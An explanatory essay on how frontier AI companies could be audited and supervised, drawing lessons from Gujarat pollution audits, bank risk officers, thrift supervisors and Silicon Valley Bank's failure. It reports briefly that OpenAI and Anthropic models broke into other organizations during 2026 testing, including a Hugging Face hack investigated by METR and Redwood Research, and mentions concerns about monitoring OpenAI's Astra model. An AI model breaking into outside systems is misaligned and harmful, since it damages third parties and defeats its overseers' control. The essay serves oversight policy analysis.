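Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit an outside audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and sends a report to the state's pollution board. Each audit team needed people with degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could ban auditors who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and even the auditors agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up numbers.

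Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions to new rules for two years.

| | Usual rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A common pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
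| Re-checks | None that the auditors knew of | Unannounced repeat measurements for 20% of readings |
| Audits that falsely showed pollution within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

In the second year, the new rules also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

To check the auditors' honesty, the researchers also sent engineers to repeat measurements at plants under the usual rules. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the legal limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

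About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the biggest cuts, probably because the board saved its harshest penalties for them.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more honestly under the new rules, when the plant couldn't replace them and someone might check their work. So the usual system didn't fail just because it attracted dishonest firms.

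The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes reinforced one another. Re-checks would do less good if plants could still pick a lenient auditor, and random assignment would do less good if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring anything.

The result is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives, but it only partly applies to AI. An engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar reading. Someone could re-check an AI auditor's work in the same way if the claim is that a filter blocks 98% of harmful requests, but not if the claim is that a model has no hidden objective. An honest AI audit also won't change much if nobody acts on it, whereas Gujarat's board could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, so plants had reason to care what an honest auditor would report.

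Assigning auditors to companies, instead of letting companies choose their own, might matter even more in AI than it did in Gujarat, because there are so few clients. Suppose an auditor has *n* equally valuable clients. The auditor loses one client by writing an honest but damaging report, and loses all of them if caught writing a false one. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, a false report loses *pn* clients on average, so the auditor is better off being honest only if *p* is greater than 1/*n*. That threshold is about 7% for an auditor with 15 clients and 25% for an auditor with four. If the client can't leave, the auditor loses nothing by being honest, so even a small chance of getting caught is enough to make honesty the better choice.

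### Knowing enough to object

Gujarat's auditors had the right degrees and still filed false reports, so competence alone doesn't make a review honest. But even an honest reviewer won't find much without understanding the model. There is less direct evidence on competence than on pay, and some of the most relevant evidence is about the companies' own staff.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. It cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI help to learn an unfamiliar programming library understood it less well, and were worse at reading and debugging code, than those who learned without it. Reviewers need these skills to spot mistakes in AI-written code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher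 at OpenAI, has said, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Bodkin and his coauthors also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code was rising while people wrote fewer review comments per line.

None of this shows that the companies' code is unsafe, since AI also finds mistakes that people miss. But a company can't rely on its staff to challenge research that none of them understand.

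Outside reviewers may understand models in general but know too little about a particular one. To judge whether a filter works, they need to know how the company tested it, which requests got past it and what the company changed afterward. An expert who sees only the public product can find flaws in it, but can't tell whether the company already knew about them.

### Banks whose risk managers had standing

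A bank can appoint a chief risk officer to please its supervisors and then ignore whoever holds the job. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, set out to learn whether standing made a difference. They studied 72 listed US banking companies, which held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they recorded six things:

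- whether the company had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether the committee met more often than average.

The researchers used a statistical method to combine the six into a single index. Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had a smaller proportion of bad loans in 2007 and 2008, earned more on their assets and had better share returns. They also had lower tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days. In an earlier version of the study, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) found that the higher-scoring banks had held fewer mortgage securities issued without government backing.

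Banks evidently found it easier to create the job of chief risk officer than to give it importance. Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so having one no longer set a bank apart. Over the whole period, the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives only about a fifth of the time. In more than two-thirds of cases, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance.

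A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and pay its risk manager well, without the second causing the first. The researchers tried to rule this out by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences in culture. Higher scores were still followed by lower risk. Further tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk couldn't explain the whole result, but the researchers acknowledge that it's very hard to separate the two explanations.

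They also found that the banks with the highest tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management than other banks over the next decade, and didn't improve it any faster. This supports the idea that culture matters. If AI companies are similar, we shouldn't assume that those with the worst incidents will do the most to strengthen their reviewers.

The study is moderately good evidence that risk managers need standing, though standing may matter less in an AI company. A bank's risk manager protects the bank from losing its own money, so the chief executive has a selfish reason to listen. An AI safety officer is also trying to protect strangers from harm that the company might never have to pay for. Investors may not push for stronger reviewers either, since banks with higher scores had better share returns in the crisis but not in ordinary years.

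The six measures would still be useful for AI. They are easy to collect, and most would apply to a head of safety. A company that says safety comes first could publish where that person ranks in pay and who can dismiss them.

### Who can stop a release from inside?

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 8, 2026, staff experts draft each risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then normally "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for development and release. They share their decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors.

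The board and the trust usually learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. Only a report that relies heavily on the comparison with competitors needs approval from the board and the trust. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree, so outsiders can't tell whether the officer has a veto.

Anthropic (2026) lists three revisions from April that gave the trust more power. The trust can now request an outside review of a risk report, it must approve the choice of outside reviewers, and Anthropic has to brief it regularly. It still can't ordinarily block a release, and it can't veto changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting it. Its role in choosing directors is probably a stronger power, but slow to use against a release planned for next week.

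Employees provide another check. Anthropic promises to show the full risk report to at least 200 of them and a lightly redacted version to most of the rest. Employees can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. It would be hard to hide that a report was seriously misleading when 200 informed people had read it, although they all work for the company and many probably own shares in it.

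OpenAI's directors have more power on paper. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the board's Safety and Security Committee began with a mandate to make recommendations. Peters's *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* reports that OpenAI later gave the committee the authority to delay launches over safety concerns. There seems to be no public case of the committee using this authority.

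In September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI when the committee had learned of the summer's breaches, what part it had played in the investigation, and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. Companies could answer such questions routinely. Directors can delay a launch only if someone tells them about the problem in time, so a record of when they were told would show whether they can actually use that power.

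Safety staff may have had even less influence. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Aleksander Mądry was the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". OpenAI later moved him to another job. This is one anonymous person's view of an earlier period, but it matches the bank study's finding about titles.

### Outside reviewers work on the company's terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and products. When a developer does grant deeper access, it usually negotiates a separate contract with each reviewer, and the public rarely sees the terms. The developer can strongly influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and whether the reviewer may publish it. Readers therefore can't tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

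Anthropic's rules for outside review of its risk reports are better than that in several ways. Reviewers must be experts in testing for dangerous abilities, and they must have reasons to be candid. The reviewing organization, the people doing the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers may publish their disagreements, and any complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

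But Anthropic has to commission such a review on its own initiative only if the report covers a model that Anthropic judges "highly capable" and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't properly assess the conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or would have doubled the pace of AI progress. Williams and Freund call this "a very high bar".

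Anthropic also judges whether a model has reached that bar. In February, it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a lower threshold, for automating the work of junior researchers, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. A company that doesn't want a review could easily decide such an uncertain case in its own favor. This makes it important that the trust can now ask for a review even if neither condition holds.

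The review would also come late. Reviewers get the risk report within a week of when the board and the trust receive it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then the two executives have approved the report, and the models it covers may have been in public use for months. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and says it may require this later.

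Reviewers see nearly the whole report, and Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions. It doesn't promise access to the model, the test records or the staff, so a reviewer may be able to show that an argument is weak but not that the evidence is wrong. Anthropic also doesn't have to follow a reviewer's recommendations. It wants the public and its employees to take the reviews seriously, so a reviewer's influence depends mostly on how much a critical review would embarrass the company.

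OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face hack. According to Representative Casar's office (2026), when a member of Congress asked for logs of the AI agents' actions, OpenAI pointed to the groups' assessments and other documents but didn't release the logs. OpenAI may have had good security reasons for withholding them, but this meant that the company under investigation was deciding who could see the evidence.

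### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

METR published its report on the hack in late August 2026. About a month later, OpenAI fired three of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The company called it a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three. It gave no details in public and did not link the dismissals to METR or the hack.

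The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

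In a joint letter on October 8, they denied leaking to a news outlet concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and denied any wrongdoing in their contacts with METR. They said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

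Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information it says the three mishandled, and the researchers have a reason to present their own conduct favorably. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an auditor, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who have caused it trouble.

Companies do have reason to control what outsiders learn. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 247 security incidents that outside firms caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. It also describes how someone at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to get into Capital One's customer data. A similar breach at an AI company could do more damage if the thief took its models.

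Even if the dismissals were justified, they could weaken future reviews. An outside reviewer learns much of what matters from employees, who know which tests failed and which questions to ask. Since OpenAI hasn't explained what employees were allowed to tell an auditor, the next person assigned to help one will probably share less than is allowed. California's whistleblower protections apparently don't cover staff who share information with a private evaluator.

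A company could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before a review begins, on what its staff may tell the reviewer. It could also require approval from the board's safety committee before dismissing the reviewer's main contact. JPMorgan's board accepted a similar rule for its chief risk officer after the London Whale losses. Requiring approval wouldn't protect anyone who had really leaked secrets, but it would mean that someone other than the person's managers had looked at the evidence.

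### What four proposals would fix

Four recent proposals address different weaknesses in outside review.

| Proposal | What an outsider checks | Problem it addresses | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 standard | Whether an evaluator had basic independence, access and openness | Readers can't tell on what terms an evaluator worked | Nothing automatic |
| Compliance review | Whether a company follows its own safety framework | Broken promises go unnoticed | Anything from no effect to a delay |
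| AI Assurance Levels | Safety claims and practices across the company, in more depth at higher levels | Shallow and deep audits look alike | The board and executives get the full report |
| Comprehension audit | Whether staff understand research that AI did for them | People approve work that nobody understands | Work on that research stops until they fix the problem |

AEF-1 is the most modest. The AI Evaluator Forum published it as a voluntary checklist that evaluators can use to report the conditions they worked under. A customer or journalist could give less weight to a favorable evaluation if the evaluator had too little access. Bodkin and colleagues note that the checklist covers access to AI systems, data and documents, but not to the code, the development process or the people who did the work. It also can't make a company accept better terms, though the company may not want to explain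 why its evaluators never fill it in.

Compliance reviews range from a ritual to a serious check. In the minimal version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm looks at organization charts and published documents, and the company announces that a review took place. The company doesn't have to delay anything if the result is bad. In the most thorough version, the accountants work with technical experts, interview staff and examine the company's systems. The company publishes a summary and puts off certain actions until it complies in the most important areas. A buyer who hears only that a company "passed a third-party compliance review" won't know how thorough the review was.

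Even the thorough version checks only whether the company kept its promises. Homewood and colleagues treat judging whether the promises are good enough as a separate job. They still expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because employees work more carefully when they expect an audit and may tell an outsider things they haven't told senior managers. But employees may also censor themselves, and the OpenAI dismissals have probably made that more likely.

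The four AI Assurance Levels would show how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage and colleagues, writing in January 2026, describe level 1 as the best auditing practice in AI at the time. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors spend months with the company, see more private information and interview staff. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

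Brundage and colleagues also want to keep auditors independent. They propose standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors, and payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, like the one that oversees the auditors of US listed companies. These proposals come fairly close to the Gujarat reforms, but they're less drastic than having a third party assign and pay every auditor. Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more audits, though the proposed independence rules would also constrain those organizations.

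A comprehension audit is more like an oral exam. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and meets the people responsible for it. Without help from AI, they have to explain in depth how the research was designed, what the code does and how they carried out the work, and they need a good grasp of the results. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does if nobody in the industry could. It's enough if each key aspect is understood by someone on the team.

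If the team fails, it has to stop work on the research, and on any release that depends on that research, until it fixes the problem, though it can appeal. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases. This is the only one of the four proposals in which a bad result automatically stops work, and the interruption is small enough that an auditor might be willing to order it.

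Auditors could examine a random sample of a company's research instead of all of it. If nobody understands 15% of the research, an auditor who picks 15 pieces at random has about a 91% chance of finding at least one that nobody understands.

But a change can be dangerous even if the team fully understands it, and a team could pass the exam by having AI coach it the night before. Bodkin and colleagues might reply that it's better for a team to know how its code works, however it learned. The larger problem is that the auditors must understand the research well enough to grade the answers, and most of the people who can do that are doing the research themselves.

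### Who is left to do the reviewing?

Anthropic admits that no well-established organizations do the kind of review it wants. Homewood and colleagues list seven options for who could do it, most of which clearly lack some of the skills or experience needed. Accounting firms know how to audit but have little experience with frontier models. Evaluation firms know the models but have less experience with formal audits, and law firms know the rules but can't run the tests.

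The people who know the most often have a financial stake in a review's result. Many of them work for a frontier AI company, and many of those who have left still own shares in one. The conflict remains when they review a competitor, since someone with shares in OpenAI has a financial reason to be too harsh on Anthropic.

Specialist evaluators who own no shares in AI companies still want those companies to invite them back. Anthropic excludes reviewers whose "revenue, reputation and success depend entirely" on continued work with AI companies. If Anthropic read "entirely" strictly, a firm that got 90% of its income from AI developers would still qualify. A broader reading could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators.

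The supply of independent reviewers could quickly run out. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 people in the world could judge a difficult safety case, 200 of them work for AI developers, and half of the rest own shares in a developer, advise one or recently left one. That leaves 50. If a thorough audit takes ten specialists several months, those 50 could audit five companies at a time, with nobody left to check the audits. Longer waiting periods for former employees would make reviewers more independent but would also reduce the number available.

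The simplest way to make better use of scarce specialists is to divide the work. Accountants can check whether a company kept its promised schedule and whether the signatures are genuine, leaving specialists free to examine the filter against biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia for this reason. Higher pay would also help. If all developers had to contribute to a common pool, it could offer reviewers salaries close to what developers pay, and no reviewer's income would depend on pleasing one company.

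Re-checking takes fewer people than auditing. Gujarat's engineers repeated only a fifth of the readings, and auditors knew that any reading might be repeated. While there are too few independent specialists to audit every AI company in depth, some could repeat a random sample of the tests that companies and their chosen evaluators have already run.

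## Would government supervisors do better than documents and audits?

Government supervisors could find problems that documents and annual audits miss, but only if they look in the right places and act early. In the 1980s, a group of US savings banks that lost nearly all their supervisors took much bigger risks, even as their reported capital figures improved. Silicon Valley Bank had many supervisors, who had 31 open findings against it when it failed in 2023.

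### What supervisors add to written rules

Bank supervisors watch a bank continuously and can press it to change a risky practice that no rule forbids, whereas a food inspector visits a restaurant now and then and checks it against a list of rules. In the speech *Clinical supervision*, Woods (2026), the outgoing head of the UK's bank regulator, compares supervisors to doctors, who form a theory of what is wrong with a patient and order tests to check it.

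Each of the largest US banks has a team of supervisors assigned only to that bank. They can read internal documents, question staff at any level and look at new products before launch. Over time they learn who makes the decisions in practice and which of last year's problems the bank never fixed. Some supervisors work inside the bank, but having access and time matters more than being on site.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes something similar for AI. The law would require companies to accept supervision before doing certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Supervisors would receive regular reports, ask for more when something worried them, and observe internal meetings. They would also see models that a company uses internally and hasn't announced. At first they might mostly pass on good safety practices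 from one company to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, order changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's license.

In the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, the goal is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion, and supervisors could achieve it. Frontier AI seems to meet the first two conditions. Detailed rules go out of date quickly, an annual audit comes after most releases, and lawsuits come after the harm. It's harder to know whether supervisors would succeed. The EU's AI Office has some of the necessary powers but has had them only since August. However, there are few frontier developers, so a government could afford a team for each.

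A supervisor's questions are also harder to prepare for than a fixed report. If a company has to report on the same 20 of its 100 security controls every quarter, it can maintain those 20, let ten others lapse, and still file clean reports. A supervisor who picks 20 of the 100 at random, without warning, has about a 90% chance of finding at least one lapsed control. A good supervisor does better than that by following up on odd answers. In the earlier example, where outside testers got nine days instead of 20, a supervisor who heard about the new launch date at a planning meeting could have asked that afternoon how it would affect the testing.

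According to Woods, governments watch banks much more closely than most companies because a deposit is a debt of the bank, so it's only as safe as the bank. The safety of most AI products doesn't depend on the company in this way, and a regulator could test the product. But the OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into other organizations in 2026 did so during the companies' own tests, so checks on finished products wouldn't have prevented the break-ins. The comparison with banks gets better as more of the danger comes from what AI companies do internally.

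### The thrifts that lost their supervisors

Supervisors spend the most time on the riskiest banks, so simply comparing banks that get more supervision with those that get less could make supervision look harmful. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, avoided this problem by using a historical accident. Their 2018 working version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, gives the details.

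In September 1983, the regional office that supervised savings and loan associations in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. These associations, known as thrifts, took deposits and mostly made home loans. The move was unrelated to the thrifts' condition; the official reason was better transportation. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 quit rather than relocate. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they divided almost 500 thrifts between them. Supervision took about two years to return to normal.

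Federally chartered thrifts in the five states still had to follow the same rules and file the same financial reports as those elsewhere. Kandrac and Schlusche compared the two groups before and after the move. They measured risk by the share of assets in commercial property loans, loans for land and construction, and subsidiaries that could do business the thrifts themselves could not. Thrifts had only recently been allowed to expand into these areas, and most of their managers had little experience with them.

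Before the move, the share had followed the same trend in both groups. Afterward it rose sharply at the thrifts that had lost their supervisors, and the researchers estimated the effect at more than seven percentage points by the end of 1985. These thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster than the others. Many had so little capital that modest losses on the extra loans could have ruined them. The increase stopped in early 1986, when other regions sent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks of intensive work.

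The thrifts' financial reports showed the riskier lending, but the headline capital figure made the thrifts look as if they were getting safer. Compared with other thrifts, their reported capital rose slightly as a share of assets, but only because they made more use of accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, the ratio fell by about one percentage point.

The result was nearly the same when the researchers left out Texas, where a property boom at the time might have tempted lenders with or without supervisors. It also appeared when they compared Arkansas with Missouri, a neighboring state where oil mattered just as little. Similar commercial banks in the region, which had different supervisors, showed no such change. By a rough estimate, the loss of supervision led to 24 extra failures and cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion.

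This is strong evidence that supervisors can restrain companies in ways that rules and reports don't, even though both researchers worked for the Federal Reserve, which supervises banks. Routine examinations also fell by 28%, so the study can't separate the value of supervisors' judgment from that of ordinary checking. The evidence applies less directly to AI. Insured deposits gave thrifts an unusually strong incentive to take big risks, and the supervisors who quit knew how to recognize a bad property loan, while nobody has comparable experience with frontier AI.

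### How Silicon Valley Bank failed under supervision

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they heard of trouble.

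The Federal Reserve (2023), SVB's main federal supervisor, assigned staff who hadn't supervised the bank to review why it failed. They found that SVB had exceeded its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, as rates rose, SVB responded to the breach by changing its model's assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits there.

A hypothetical bank shows how much this assumption matters. It has $90 in deposits, $10 of shareholders' money, and $100 in bonds that lose about 6% of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rise. If rates rise by two points, the bonds lose $12. But the bank saves interest on deposits that customers leave at the old, low rate. If the model assumes they stay for two years, the saving is worth about $3.60 and the net loss is $8.40. If it assumes five years, the saving is $9 and the net loss is $3.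 If every customer leaves tomorrow, the bank loses the full $12 and is insolvent.

SVB also gave up contracts that would have protected it against rising interest rates. Its senior managers' pay depended on short-term profits and the share price, with no adjustment for risk. The bank had no chief risk officer for most of its last year. Supervisors foresaw many of the problems.

| Date | What supervisors saw | What they did |
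|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | Weak management of interest-rate risk | Gave advice, but made no formal finding |
| November 2021 | Basic weaknesses in planning for a shortage of cash | Made six findings, but kept the rating satisfactory |
| May 2022 | A risk-management program that was "not effective" | Made three findings |
| July 2022 | SVB failed its own test of whether it could survive 30 days of withdrawals | Treated the shortfall as "operational" |
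| August 2022 | Widespread weaknesses in management | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Unreliable models of interest-rate risk | Made one finding and planned another downgrade |

On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10. Regulators closed the bank that day. Supervisors had not yet finalized their planned downgrade of SVB. They had also spent more than seven months preparing an agreement on what the bank had to fix, but had not delivered it.

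The Federal Reserve reviewers called the supervisors' whole approach "too deliberative" and gave several reasons for the delay. A new team took over in 2021 and inherited good ratings from the years when SVB was smaller. When the team found serious weaknesses that November, staff wondered whether they could reasonably lower a rating given only in July. Supervisors usually sought agreement from Washington before changing a rating. Recent policy had also put more of the burden of proof on them, and the rules gave growing banks a long time to meet the standards for large banks.

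SVB's board often treated the findings as "a compliance exercise". In November 2021, supervisors criticized SVB's plan for raising emergency cash, and SVB had only partly fixed it when the bank failed, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

Supervisors who focus on process can also miss the danger. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, a 2026 paper by Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, concludes from the released records that supervisors looked almost entirely at how SVB managed its risk of running out of cash, rather than at its actual position. At the end of 2022, SVB reported $15 billion in equity, but at market prices its equity was minus $3 billion. Bank analysts knew about the losses on SVB's bonds. The Federal Reserve's open findings included some on cybersecurity, outside suppliers and sanctions, which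 were worth fixing but didn't cause the bank to fail.

The reviewers had less than seven weeks and the benefit of hindsight. The public also seldom hears about banks that supervisors saved. Tarullo thinks that studies of larger groups of banks, taken together, suggest that supervision has made banks safer. But SVB's failure suggests that giving supervisors access is not enough by itself.

### Supervisors can have checklists too

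Tarullo attributes such failures to supervisors doing what their own bosses can check. Agency leaders can't follow each supervisor's daily work, so they set priorities, which grow into a checklist as new worries are added. Completing the checklist counts as doing the job, so a supervisor who spends a month on a hunch instead will be in trouble if something on the list goes wrong. Tarullo has asked many supervisors about this over the years, and they generally answered that a bank failure was unlikely and far off, while ignoring the leadership's priorities would damage their careers immediately.

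The checklist also creates pointless work for banks. To show that they have covered an item, supervisors may write up minor problems or insist on a standard procedure when the bank's own works just as well. Agency leaders hear about this because banks complain, but nobody complains when a supervisor overlooks a flaw in a bank's risk model. Supervisors can therefore give a bank good reason to resent them and still miss the problem that makes it fail.

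US regulators have recently told supervisors to focus less on process. In October 2025, the OCC and the FDIC proposed defining an "unsafe or unsound" practice mainly as one likely to materially harm a bank's finances, and the Federal Reserve adopted a similar policy. The 2026 model guidance, which examiners can't criticize banks for ignoring, is part of the same change. Tarullo agrees that supervisors have sometimes neglected a bank's finances while studying its procedures, but he calls the idea that they should address only material financial risks "badly misguided". Outsiders can't tell whether validation of banks' risk models is among the processes that supervisors now skip.

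SVB's ratings support Tarullo's objection. In August 2022, seven months before SVB failed, supervisors rated its capital and liquidity satisfactory and its governance deficient. The governance rating, which was about process, was the only clear warning among the three. Under a change the Federal Reserve made in November 2025, a large bank with that combination of ratings can still count as "well managed".

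AI supervisors would depend on process even more than bank supervisors do, because they couldn't recalculate an AI company's danger the way bank supervisors can recalculate a balance sheet at market prices. They could still tie their questions to a particular harm. If they ask whether a company has an incident policy, it can simply produce a document. They would do better to ask who can stop a test if a model reaches the internet, and when that person last stopped one.

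### The proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to supervision because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Its effect would depend largely on what powers those evaluators had. The old thrift system had examiners who checked the books but couldn't ask for corrections, and separate supervisors who could, but the two groups communicated badly. An evaluator who finds something dangerous and then has to persuade an office in Washington to act would be in much the same position as those examiners. Most of the draft's measures would also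 take 18 months to start, and by then companies will have replaced today's models several times.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would shift the burden of proof, which slowed SVB's supervisors, to the company, which would have to wait until the regulator was satisfied. But officials would face great pressure to approve a finished model that customers wanted, and approval at release would come too late to address dangers that arise in testing.

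Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, which could leave officials with little to cite when a company refuses a request. Even Woods, who wants supervisors to use their judgment, considers clear rules essential. Without them, companies don't know what officials expect, and the public can't tell whether officials are doing their job.

Blocking a model is a drastic step, and bank regulators have found drastic powers hard to use. In the 19th century, the OCC's main legal power against a national bank was to close it. The OCC often held back because closing a bank could cut off credit to its customers. Congress let regulators order banks to stop particular unsafe practices in 1966 and added fines in 1978. An AI regulator would also need smaller measures, such as requiring another week of tests or cutting off a model's internet access until the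 company fixes a fault.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a similar system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. That would give evaluators at least twice the time the EU Code considers enough for most tests.

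### Who would capture whom?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He presumably meant that a company gets the government to adopt rules that hurt its competitors, but the phrase can also mean that officials become too friendly with the companies they oversee.

Sacks's charge is partly plausible, because Anthropic already has safety staff and documents that a new competitor would have to pay for. But the waiting period would most hurt whichever company had the strongest model, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. Anthropic's motives matter less than the details of a law, such as whether a newcomer could get a decision as quickly as an established company.

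Once supervision begins, the bigger danger is that officials become too lenient. Woods thinks close and continuous contact makes this risk unusually high, because supervisors deal with very capable executives and share their interest in the bank's health. Many people blame the hope of a well-paid job at the bank. Tarullo doubts this explains much and cites research suggesting that banks hire supervisors for their expertise, not as a reward for leniency. That research may be less reassuring in AI, where a supervisor could probably earn several times a government salary by joining an AI company.

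Political pressure may do more harm than job offers. In January 2006, bank regulators proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans. In good times, hardly anyone asks supervisors to be stricter. If an AI regulator delayed a model, the company, its investors and its customers would object at once, while the people saved from harm would never know that the delay had helped them.

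A regulator in the Commerce Department would have little protection from this pressure, because the president can fire the department's secretary. Making it an independent agency might not help. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, and Tarullo expects the reasoning to cover most other agencies. A new administration could therefore privately tell supervisors to be less strict without changing the law, and outsiders might not notice for years.

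### What AI supervisors would need

SVB's supervision team had grown to about 20 people. Teams of that size at five AI companies would need 100 people, twice the 50 independent specialists in the earlier illustration. At $500,000 each, they would cost $50 million a year, or 0.25% of the revenue of one company that takes in $20 billion. A fee on developers could easily cover that, but government pay rules might not allow such salaries. Wills thinks some talented people would accept less money for the chance to serve the public and make real decisions.

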